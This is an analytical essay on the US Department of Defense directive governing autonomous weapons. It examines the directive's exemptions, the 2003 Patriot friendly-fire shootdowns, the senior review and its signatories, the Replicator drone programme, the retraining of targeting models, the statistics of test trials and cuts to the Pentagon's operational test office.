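The exemption for supervised defence assumes that an approaching object is an attacker and that the operator can prevent a mistake. Both assumptions failed during the invasion of Iraq, nine years before the first directive. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. A Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Another American fighter bombed a radar after a Patriot wrongly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

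The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. The Patriot's computer contained criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement.

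The inquiry named eight contributory factors, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists. They include the criteria, the rules of engagement, aircraft routing, and training that taught crews to react quickly and engage early. The Tornado's identification friend or foe equipment, which signals to a radar that an aircraft is friendly, had also probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004). Another factor was "autonomous" operation by the battery. FlightGlobal connects this with the state of the battery's communications equipment, so the word probably means that the battery was working apart from the wider command network, not that the launcher was choosing its own targets.

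The American inquiry gave more weight to the machine's role. The Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary of its classified report. According to SpaceNews's reading of the summary, the Patriots had too much autonomy, which likely contributed to the shootdowns, and the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also faulted the identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

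A Patriot battery used in this way would be exempt under both versions of the directive. It defends a base with people on it, its crew can intervene, and its target is materiel, even if that target is an aircraft with two people inside. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so a mistaken identification doesn't remove it. The supervision was also weaker than it looked. The British findings described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology to make decisions. A crew that trusts the computer's classification can do little to correct a mistake.

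Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News, so two of the eleven objects they reportedly brought down were friendly aircraft. Each missile was a time-critical attack, but nine over a whole invasion hardly amount to saturation. The crews could probably have kept more human control over the system most of the time, at some risk of reacting too late. The board still called the Patriot a "substantial success".

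It is less clear that a senior review would have saved the three airmen. The rules of engagement, the airspace routes and the battery's communications all depended on how commanders ran the war, and officials may approve a weapon many years before it is used in one. A review would have had a better chance of addressing the identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had made a robust fix. Three senior officials could have withheld their signatures until someone did. They could also have decided, as their predecessors apparently had, that the incoming missiles were the greater danger.

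### The missing rule on lost communications

The department dropped the 2012 condition that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not attack new targets after losing contact, and may have removed a safeguard just as jamming was making it inconvenient. At the CSIS event, Allen suggested that when an enemy jams the link to a remotely piloted system, the system is either useless or autonomous, and Horowitz replied, "Exactly." The 2012 condition allowed a third possibility, in which the weapon finishes attacking a target the operator has already selected. Neither man mentioned the deleted condition, so the exchange shows an interest in autonomy as an answer to jamming, but not why the department dropped it.

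The argument that the condition was redundant is stronger. A drone designed to find new targets after losing contact now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review unless another exemption covers it. A weapon that failed to meet the 2012 condition could also go to the senior review, so the condition wasn't a ban.

The two versions differ for a drone that attacks new targets by accident. Suppose an operator selects a truck, the link fails, and the drone's seeker locks on to a different truck nearby. Nobody intended the drone to work autonomously, so the 2023 text exempts it from senior review, and only the directive's general rules on failures and unfinished engagements apply. Unlike the old condition, these rules also cover weapons on crewed aircraft. But testers could check the old condition by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The 2023 glossary defines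 minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves more room for argument about whether a drone has passed.

### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The organisation that builds an autonomous weapon decides whether it needs senior review, because the 2023 text makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting the weapons that need approval. The Working Group advises on whether a weapon needs review only if the organisation asks. The text does not expressly allow the reviewers to require review of a weapon that its builder has classed as exempt.

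The main check is that officials must document a finding that a weapon is exempt, which the 2023 text expects them to do before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre calls this a box to check and expects it to help stop weapons from missing a required review, since the 2012 text didn't require anyone in the acquisition process to ask whether a weapon needed one. However, the directive doesn't require programmes to send the record to the reviewers or publish it.

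There is a good case for letting the services classify their own weapons, since their engineers know best what a weapon does. The department also discusses which weapons need review. According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed official told campaigners at a briefing in January 2023 that it was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they should be reviewed. But with borderline weapons, a programme office has to interpret words such as "defending" and "time-critical", and it can avoid two rounds of senior approval by reading them broadly.

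There is some evidence that project teams apply the Pentagon's AI policies unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo that isn't binding as the directive is. The survey also didn't cover exemptions from senior review. Still, the findings make it harder to assume that every team will classify its weapon carefully when nobody else is checking.

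Outsiders can't check either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials in practice did not discuss which weapons had been, were or would be subject to review. A weapon that appears on no public list could be exempt, awaiting review or already approved. Sending each written determination to the Under Secretary for Policy would take little effort, and the determinations could stay classified. This would let an office with no stake in the weapon see how broadly each service interprets the exemptions.

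## When approval is needed, and when a changed weapon needs it again

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 glossary did not define "formal development" or "fielding", so a programme office had to work out for itself when each began. The Department of Defense defined both terms in 2023.

For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, where officials decide a technology is mature enough to engineer into a product. For other programmes it starts after the preliminary design review, a technical check on the basic design at the end of the technology maturation and risk reduction phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, or putting it into that use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". The reviewers therefore see designs and plans before formal development,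 while changes are still fairly cheap, and a finished weapon with test results before fielding.

The definition of fielding applies however the department buys the weapon. It explicitly covers middle tier acquisitions (a faster route for prototypes and quick purchases) and demonstrations of new technology, so a service can't postpone the approval by calling a weapon in operational use a prototype. The earlier approval, required before formal development, is easier to miss because a programme on a faster route may have no Milestone B and no separate phase for maturing technology. Its managers could reach fielding without an obvious point at which to request that approval.

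### Laboratory work, prototypes and exercises

Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense explained that this phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. It reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still in this phase, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

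Horowitz's remark is accurate about the senior review but too broad for the rest of the directive. A team building an experimental weapon must still follow the directive's rules on human judgment and testing, but it can build a working autonomous weapon and fire it on a range before any reviewer has seen it.

Exercises don't count as fielding either. In 2021 the Army held a live-fire exercise with a stand-in for a planned robotic combat vehicle. Under the 2023 definition, the exercise would not have been fielding even if the vehicle had selected its own targets. Once the reviewers have approved formal development, troops can train with the weapon for years before it needs the second approval.

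The freedom to experiment makes sense because reviewers need evidence that only trials can provide. But by the time a service asks for approval, it may already have a supplier, a working weapon and officers who want to keep it.

### Experiments in a war zone

Commanders sometimes want to try new weapons where they would use them. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history of the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme, describes a planning meeting in September 2023 where military commands offered lists of systems they had tried in pilot projects. They included Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and Southern Command, which covers Latin America. Some commands volunteered to be "operational testbeds". That phrase combines operations and testing, which the directive's definition separates, although nothing in the account indicates that these systems selected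 their own targets.

If a unit in the Middle East tries out an autonomous drone on its own firing range, that is an experiment. If the unit also keeps the drone on alert and would launch it in an attack, the drone is available for operational use, even if engineers collect data on every flight. The definition has no rule for cases that fit both descriptions, but operational use is the better test because the definition covers demonstrations and prototypes in operational use. The ban on unapproved use by commanders also applies whether or not the department has fielded the weapon, so a single shot at an enemy would need approval even if the service called the deployment an experiment.

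A harder case is an armed drone that searches a combat zone with its weapon locked and records what it would have attacked. It has used no force, but someone could unlock the weapon in an emergency. The service could keep the trial clearly experimental by removing the warhead, since the directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms.

### A drone bought ready-made

Suppose a company designs an armed autonomous drone with its own money and the Army buys it as is. The 2023 text requires both reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, only for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. The department never develops this drone, so the drone needs only the approval before fielding. Horowitz similarly described the process to Breaking Defense as a check "either prior to development or prior to fielding". The 2012 text required approval at both points and had no provision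 for weapons the department had not developed.

With only one review, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing across the department, never has to sign. The reviewers also don't see the drone until its design is complete, so they can refuse it, but changing it will be expensive.

A weapon needs approval before it is fielded. Buying it does not require approval, so the Army could buy thousands of these drones and store them while it waited for signatures, but it would waste the money if approval were refused. A prudent buyer would ask the Working Group for advice before signing the contract.

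If the Army buys a weapon and then adds its own target-recognition software, it may have begun developing the weapon. But it is unclear whether a small software project ever reaches formal development, and so whether the modified weapon needs one approval or two.

### Replicator and its successors

Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, seven months after she approved the new directive. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them, and would offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, adds two other reasons for fielding many cheap systems: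 they are harder to destroy than a few expensive ones, and the enemy may have to use a costly interceptor on each.

Mobility Engineering's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program* reported that Hicks stressed Replicator was not a new programme of record, meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget. The military services nominated systems, often ones they were already working on, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, coordinated the effort. Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. Since Replicator had no Milestone B of its own, the directive's requirements depended on how far along each system already was.

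| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Hicks approves the first group of systems |
| May 2024 | The department names some of them, and deliveries begin within weeks |
| September 2024 | Secretary Lloyd Austin directs a second effort, Replicator 2, against small drones |
| November 2024 | Hicks announces a second group for the original effort, including software that lets drones work together |
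| August 2025 | The two-year deadline arrives, and Secretary Pete Hegseth moves Replicator 2 to a new counter-drone task force, JIATF 401 |
| September 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports that the original effort has moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command |
| January 2026 | JIATF 401 announces its first Replicator 2 purchase |

The department probably missed its target. The Congressional Research Service cites a former defence official who said the department had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite a former Defense Innovation Unit officer who put deliveries by that June in the hundreds, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman had left office and can't say whether the department met its target by the deadline or later.

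Officials said little about how the directive applied to Replicator. In August 2023 Hicks said its systems would follow the department's responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomy, according to ExecutiveGov. Asked the next month whether the systems were weapons, she replied that the two were "not synonymous" and that the systems had many other uses. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, published a letter quoting that answer and urging the department to clarify that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons. Hicks and Sherman discuss the programme's money, secrecy and name at length, but not the directive.

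The omission can't be due to ignorance of the rule. Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive, advised on whether Replicator was technically feasible. Hicks, who had the power to waive the review, oversaw the programme with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and one of the reviewers. This could have made reviews faster, since the necessary people already met regularly, but it also gave two officials responsible for meeting the deadline authority over a safeguard that might delay the programme.

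The deadline gave programme managers a reason to keep a person selecting the targets. Zachary Kallenborn pointed out in The Cipher Brief's *DoD's Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine* that autonomous targeting would require additional review and lengthen the schedule. The systems the department named publicly fit this explanation. A person selects the target for the Switchblade 600 and can do so for the Altius-600, and the Ghost-X and C-100 drones fall outside the directive if they are unarmed. But the department kept most of its selections secret, so the named systems may not be typical. The software in the second group could also make the department's existing drones autonomous if it gave them targets that no operator had selected.

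Replicator's successors are larger and better funded. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a budget law of July 2025 put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had chosen. That November, the Army Secretary said he wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. Reviewers approve a type of weapon, so more drones of the same type don't require more reviews, but a wide range of models that are updated often would.

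Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and that December Vincent (2026) reported deadlines for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new manager for unmanned systems doesn't clearly belong to any of the groups whose heads must submit weapons for review. The approval requirement still applies to the whole department, but an update to the directive should specify who submits the weapons that such a manager controls.

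### When a change ends an approval

The 2012 directive required developers to retest modified software and barred commanders from modifying weapons for uses that lacked the required approval, but it did not specify when a change to an approved weapon would require a new senior review. Under the 2023 version, a modified weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval.

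Whether a changed weapon needs new approval depends on the scope of the original approval, which the reviewers can draw widely or narrowly. Adding a new type of warship to a weapon's targets might be within the scope if they approved it for attacking ships at sea, but might require six more signatures if they approved it for only one class of destroyer.

The rule also covers modified weapons, but if the enemy invents a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, the decoy probably doesn't trigger a new review by itself. The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes that call for more testing, and commanders must use the weapon consistently with its approval. This monitoring may be weak in practice. KJZZ reported that in a Government Accountability Office survey of ten AI projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.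 The ten included tools other than weapons, so the result is only suggestive.

### A drone retrained every week

Suppose reviewers have approved a drone to find and attack mobile air-defence launchers in open desert without an operator selecting each one. Its developers retrain the recognition model weekly on new footage. The table gives the probable treatment of five updates.

| Update | Probable treatment |
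|---|---|
| More pictures of the same launchers | Testing only |
| Launchers under a new pattern of camouflage | Testing, with a new review if the countermeasure goes well beyond what the reviewers considered |
| Launchers parked in towns | New review, because the environment is different |
| Fuel trucks that travel with the launchers | New review, because the targets are different |
| A new type of model for the same targets and places | Unclear, because the algorithm is different but the use is not |

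The directive doesn't define "algorithms". Retraining changes the numerical values that determine what a model recognises, so every update changes the algorithm in some sense. If every update counted as substantial, the reviewers would have to provide six signatures a week. If only a change in the model's basic structure counted, developers could alter the drone's behaviour greatly without a new review. A better test would be how much the behaviour has changed, measured, for instance, by running each version on the same set of test scenes, including civilian vehicles that look like launchers.

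Developers should compare each update with the version that the reviewers approved, as the directive's wording implies, not with the previous update. If they updated the weapon weekly and accepted any version whose rate of false identifications was no more than 10 per cent higher than the last one's, the rate could more than double in eight weeks, even though no single update looked important.

### Rapid reprogramming and advance approval

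The 2023 text also requires testers to confirm that AI systems can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. Before approving a weapon for fielding, reviewers must verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon may still lose its approval if the change is large.

The two requirements are compatible if reprogramming restores the behaviour that the reviewers approved, as most corrections should. But suppose the drone starts mistaking buses for launchers and the only fix is a substantially different model. The new model would need fresh approval, while the faulty one would still be approved. A sensible commander would ground the drone, but a commander under attack might keep flying it with the faulty model.

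Reviewers could reduce the problem by approving a range of changes in advance. They could list the permitted targets and environments, set a maximum error rate on a fixed test, and allow any update within those limits. The Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices that use AI get advance authorisation for a described set of software changes. Nothing in the directive appears to prevent weapons reviewers from doing the same, since a weapon needs no new review if a previous approval covers it.

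Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 sets a similar rule for weapons safety reviews, but not for the senior review. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. If the memo's rule on repeat reviews applied to the senior review, an update that made the drone safer would not need a new review, even if its algorithm was very different. The service could also decide for itself that a change created no new risk.

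*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, limits the rule to the same "configuration". A drone that gets a new model every week arguably never has the same configuration twice, so that wording might not help it at all. An advance approval would have to define the range of permitted changes by how the drone performs, and someone other than its developers would have to run the weekly test.

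## Who signs and what they must verify

The 2023 text changed two of the three signatures on the senior review.

| Stage | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
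| Before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |

One signature now depends on the stage of review because the acquisition post was split in 2018. The 2023 text does not explain why the Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman.

All three reviewers must approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. The directive has no majority vote, tie-break or appeal. It sets no deadline, so a reviewer who never answers also blocks the weapon. A service that doesn't get approval can change the design and reapply, or seek a waiver.

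A veto is most useful when the person who holds it has no stake in the weapon. Under Secretary for Policy Elbridge Colby and the Vice Chairman do not run weapons programmes. Emil Michael, whom the Department of War lists as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is closer to them. Breaking Defense reported that in August 2025 he took control of the Defense Innovation Unit, which had coordinated Replicator. If that unit wanted to develop an autonomous drone, he would be one of the three people who must approve it. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, his office also gives administrative support to the new manager for unmanned systems, although the manager reports to the Deputy Secretary.

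The 2012 arrangement had a similar weakness, because the acquisition under secretary oversaw weapons buying. Having such an official sign has some merit, though, because someone who works with the technology is more likely to notice a weak design.

### The Working Group and the file

The Working Group prepares the case for the reviewers but makes no decisions. Horowitz describes its job as to "put the paper package together" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. Breaking Defense reports that he told reporters the senior officials were still "ultimately making the call".

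The Under Secretary for Policy appoints the chair. The other members come from the two other under secretaries' offices, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and AI Office, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's lawyers. All must be government employees or serving members of the military, which excludes contractors. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments have no seats, so the group is somewhat independent of the organisation that wants the weapon, though most of the evidence must still come from that organisation. Michael also took over the Chief Digital and AI Office in August 2025, so one reviewer now oversees two of the offices with seats.

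Under secretaries have little time to study test data, so the file probably influences their decision a good deal. A service may also ask the Working Group to identify likely problems before the review, and then fix or drop the weapon before anyone formally refuses it.

Little is public about what happens between the request and the signatures. The directive doesn't prescribe the file's contents or require the reviewers to meet or give written reasons. The group's charter, which the Under Secretary for Policy approves, may settle some of these points.

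### An out-of-date address

The Department of Defense tells applicants to mark their requests for the attention of the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, but that office no longer exists under that name. DefenseScoop's *In major reorg, Pentagon forms new Force Development and Emerging Capabilities Office* reported that the department set up the office in late 2021 and merged it with the Force Development Directorate in 2023, the year the directive came out. Horowitz led the merged office.

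The merged office also seems to be gone. It was still on the Department of War's list of policy offices in October 2025. A memo of 8 October 2025 then reshuffled the officials under Colby, according to Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025). By June 2026, the department's list had an office for "Strategy and Force Development" and none with "emerging capabilities" in its name. An older web page for the merged office is still online and lists an acting head.

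The Strategy and Force Development office is the most likely to have inherited the role in weapons reviews. Its mission statement in the Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development* covers strategy, planning scenarios and talks with foreign counterparts, but not autonomous weapons. Austin Dahmer, the nominee to lead the branch above it, also left out weapons reviews when he described that post's duties in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Austin Dahmer*. These omissions are only weak evidence against the office having the role, because the merged office's page, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, doesn't mention the reviews either.

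A request would probably still reach someone, because the Under Secretary is responsible for receiving it. But one of the main improvements of 2023 was that a programme office knew whom to contact, and now it may have to find out. The June 2026 memorandum also ordered a yearly review of the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and that review would be an opportunity to update the contact details.

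### Seven checks before formal development

The directive lists what the reviewers must verify but not what evidence they should accept. The table suggests suitable evidence for the drone in the previous section, which hunts mobile air-defence launchers in open desert.

| What reviewers verify | Evidence that could satisfy them | In the 2012 text? |
|---|---|---|
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | An account of who decides what before launch and what they know at that point, with trials of the controls by officers who would use them | Yes |
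| The weapon completes engagements within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Limits on search area and flight time in the software, and a demonstration that the drone turns back at the edge | Time only |
| The design and the plan for its use account for risks to anything that is not a target | A survey of what else moves in the area, and results showing how the recognition software handles similar vehicles | No |
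| The design minimises failures and their consequences, including tampering and hacking | A list of the ways the drone could go wrong, with a remedy for each, and reports from people who tried to break in | Yes |
| Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the harm a mistake could do | A plan that fixes the number of trials, the places, the decoys and the pass mark | Yes |
| For weapons with AI, plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | A plan to record the sources of training data, and a way to switch off a drone that misbehaves | No |
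| A preliminary legal review is complete | The review itself | Yes |

The requirement for human judgment is the hardest to define. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied the 2012 text and separated direct control, where a person can step in, from control through the weapon's design. They found that the directive relies mostly on design. The main exception, which they class as direct control, is the rule that a weapon must stop or ask for input if it can't finish an engagement as intended. On their reading, a button for approving each shot would not satisfy the reviewers by itself. They quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks, which argued that an operator who presses such a button by reflex exercises little judgment.

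Reviewers need to know how well the people who launch a drone can predict what it will do. An officer who sends it into an area of 50 square kilometres after checking that day's surveillance for civilian traffic can make a specific judgment about the risk to civilians. The officer has little basis for that judgment if the drone may search a whole province for a week, even if the limits on time and area are clearly written.

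Reviewers judge risks to non-targets against what the commander and operator intend. A commander who accepts a high risk to passing trucks could therefore formally satisfy this check, and the limit would have to come from the law of war.

The AI principles may be less settled than the checklist implies. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered the department in January 2026 to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reassess earlier restraints. The directive includes the full text of the five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), so reviewers must apply them as long as that text remains in force. But it only cites the strategy for implementing them, so the department could change that part of the check without amending the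 directive.

### Seven checks before fielding

The checks before fielding concern the people who will operate the weapon as much as the weapon itself.

| What reviewers verify | Evidence that could satisfy them | In the 2012 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow human judgment and lawful use | Exercises in which ordinary crews plan missions, including some where the right decision is not to launch | Yes |
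| Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures | Inspection reports, and a team that receives data from units and has the power to ground the drone | Yes, without the monitoring |
| Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that developers can reprogram it quickly | Trial results, and a timed exercise in which developers correct a fault that testers planted | Yes, without the reprogramming |
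| Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them | Training records, and a test of whether operators can predict what the drone will do | Yes |
| Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off | Trials in which tired operators under time pressure read the display correctly and stop the drone | Yes |
| The use of AI will follow the department's AI principles | Records of the training data, and tests that cover each approved use | No |
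| The legal review is complete | The review itself | Yes |

Reviewers must verify that testing and evaluation "assess" the weapon's performance, reliability and suitability, but the list sets no passing standard. Read literally, a thorough test that the weapon failed would satisfy this requirement, though no reviewer would read it that way. The Department of Defense instead makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. That official doesn't sign before fielding, when most of the test results arrive. The director of the operational test office never signs, although the office has a seat on the Working Group.

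Some of these checks also rely on documents that have changed since 2023. The check on safety measures cites the manual for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process by which the military decided what equipment it needed. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* has since ordered that process to be significantly reformed, and a reviewer may struggle to tell which parts of the manual still apply.

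Doctrine matters more because two checks depend on it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine. The new version envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it doesn't supply the ethical guidelines it calls for. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

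Reviewers might have approved the desert drone because doctrine told operators to watch each flight. If new doctrine let one operator watch fifty flights at once, the approval would lose part of its basis. But the change would require a new review only if it also altered the weapon's missions, targets or environment. The reviewers could protect themselves by writing the number of drones per operator into the approval.

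### From "ensure" to "verify"

Under the 2012 text, the reviewers "shall ensure" that each condition holds, while under the 2023 text they "will verify" it. The duty has changed from making sure that each condition is met to checking whether it is. On a literal reading, a reviewer who signed for a faulty weapon under the 2012 text had failed in the duty even if every document looked right, whereas a reviewer today can check properly and still approve a faulty weapon.

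The newer verb, "verify," better describes what an under secretary can do, and it implies that the reviewer looks at evidence. But the directive doesn't define it. A reviewer who reads a two-page summary from the Working Group and one who questions the test engineers could both claim to have verified the same condition.

The 2012 directive also made the under secretary for acquisition responsible for the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability. The 2023 version gives the corresponding duty to the under secretary for research and engineering. It covers establishing standards for developmental testing but does not mention enforcing them. The change may have little practical effect, since that office still oversees and evaluates developmental testing.

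The general testing rule's switch from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is easier to defend, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never attack the wrong thing. Tests can only show, with a stated level of confidence, that it does so less often than some rate. The directive doesn't specify the rate or the level of confidence.

### How many clean trials

If the drone has the same probability p of making an unintended engagement in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. If testers observe no unintended engagements in n trials, they can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5 per cent.

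The largest failure rate p that testers can't reject after n trials without a failure solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To say that it is probably below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

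| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 47 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Good weapons can also fail this test. A drone whose true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the 1 in 1,000 standard, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. A sensible test plan would therefore run more trials, allow a few failures, and set both numbers before anyone sees the results.

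The reviewers need to know what counted as a trial. If each flight passes 20 trucks that resemble launchers, and the drone attacks 1 in 1,000 of them by mistake, about 2 per cent of flights will end in an unintended engagement. From the same data, testers who counted trucks would report an error rate 20 times lower than testers who counted flights. The expected number of mistakes also depends on how many drones are launched. At 1 mistake in 1,000 flights, a force that launched 5,000 drones should expect about five.

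Three thousand flights past the same ten trucks on the same range are far from 3,000 independent trials, because the software might recognise those ten perfectly and fail on an eleventh. The trials have to vary the vehicles, light, dust, terrain and camouflage roughly as they would vary in war, and nobody knows in advance exactly how that will be. Calculations from the trials also can't account for a decoy that the enemy invents afterwards.

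Testers can collect some of this evidence without destroying anything, because a reusable drone can fly with its warhead removed and record what it would have attacked. At ten well-separated encounters per flight, 3,000 encounters take 300 flights, which is expensive for a cheap drone but possible for a weapon that the services mean to buy in thousands. Simulators can run far more encounters, and the 2023 text requires testers to use automated tools whenever feasible when they retest software after a change. Testers still need enough real flights to show that the simulator matches the desert.

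Software updates make testing much harder. If developers retrain the drone every week and each version needs its own 3,000 trials, the testers must run about 430 a day. They could reuse evidence from an earlier version if they could show that the new one behaves the same way in the relevant respects, but they would largely need the trials to show that.

The directive allows reviewers to ask for less testing, because test plans need only meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. Reviewers could reasonably approve a weapon that hunts warships far from shipping lanes after a few hundred trials, because there is little else for it to hit. For the desert drone, they could approve a small area that surveillance has shown to be empty and widen it as evidence accumulates. The worst choice would be to approve broad use after a few dozen successful demonstrations,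 which are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20.

### The test office after the cuts

For the largest programmes, the reviewers depend on the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to tell them whether the trials were realistic. The office, which Congress requires the Pentagon to have, sets standards for operational testing and approves the services' test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list. Operational testing checks whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

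On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo argued that the office had redundant functions that weren't required by law and slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported. The memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank that supported the office, then received notice that all its work for the office was over, CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes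 weapons-testing office* reported.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The changes had streamlined some processes, but the officers who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Access to test data suffered for about two months when the support contract stopped. The officers have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures support them. The authorised civilian posts that GAO lists add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the department had restored about a quarter of the posts it cut. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

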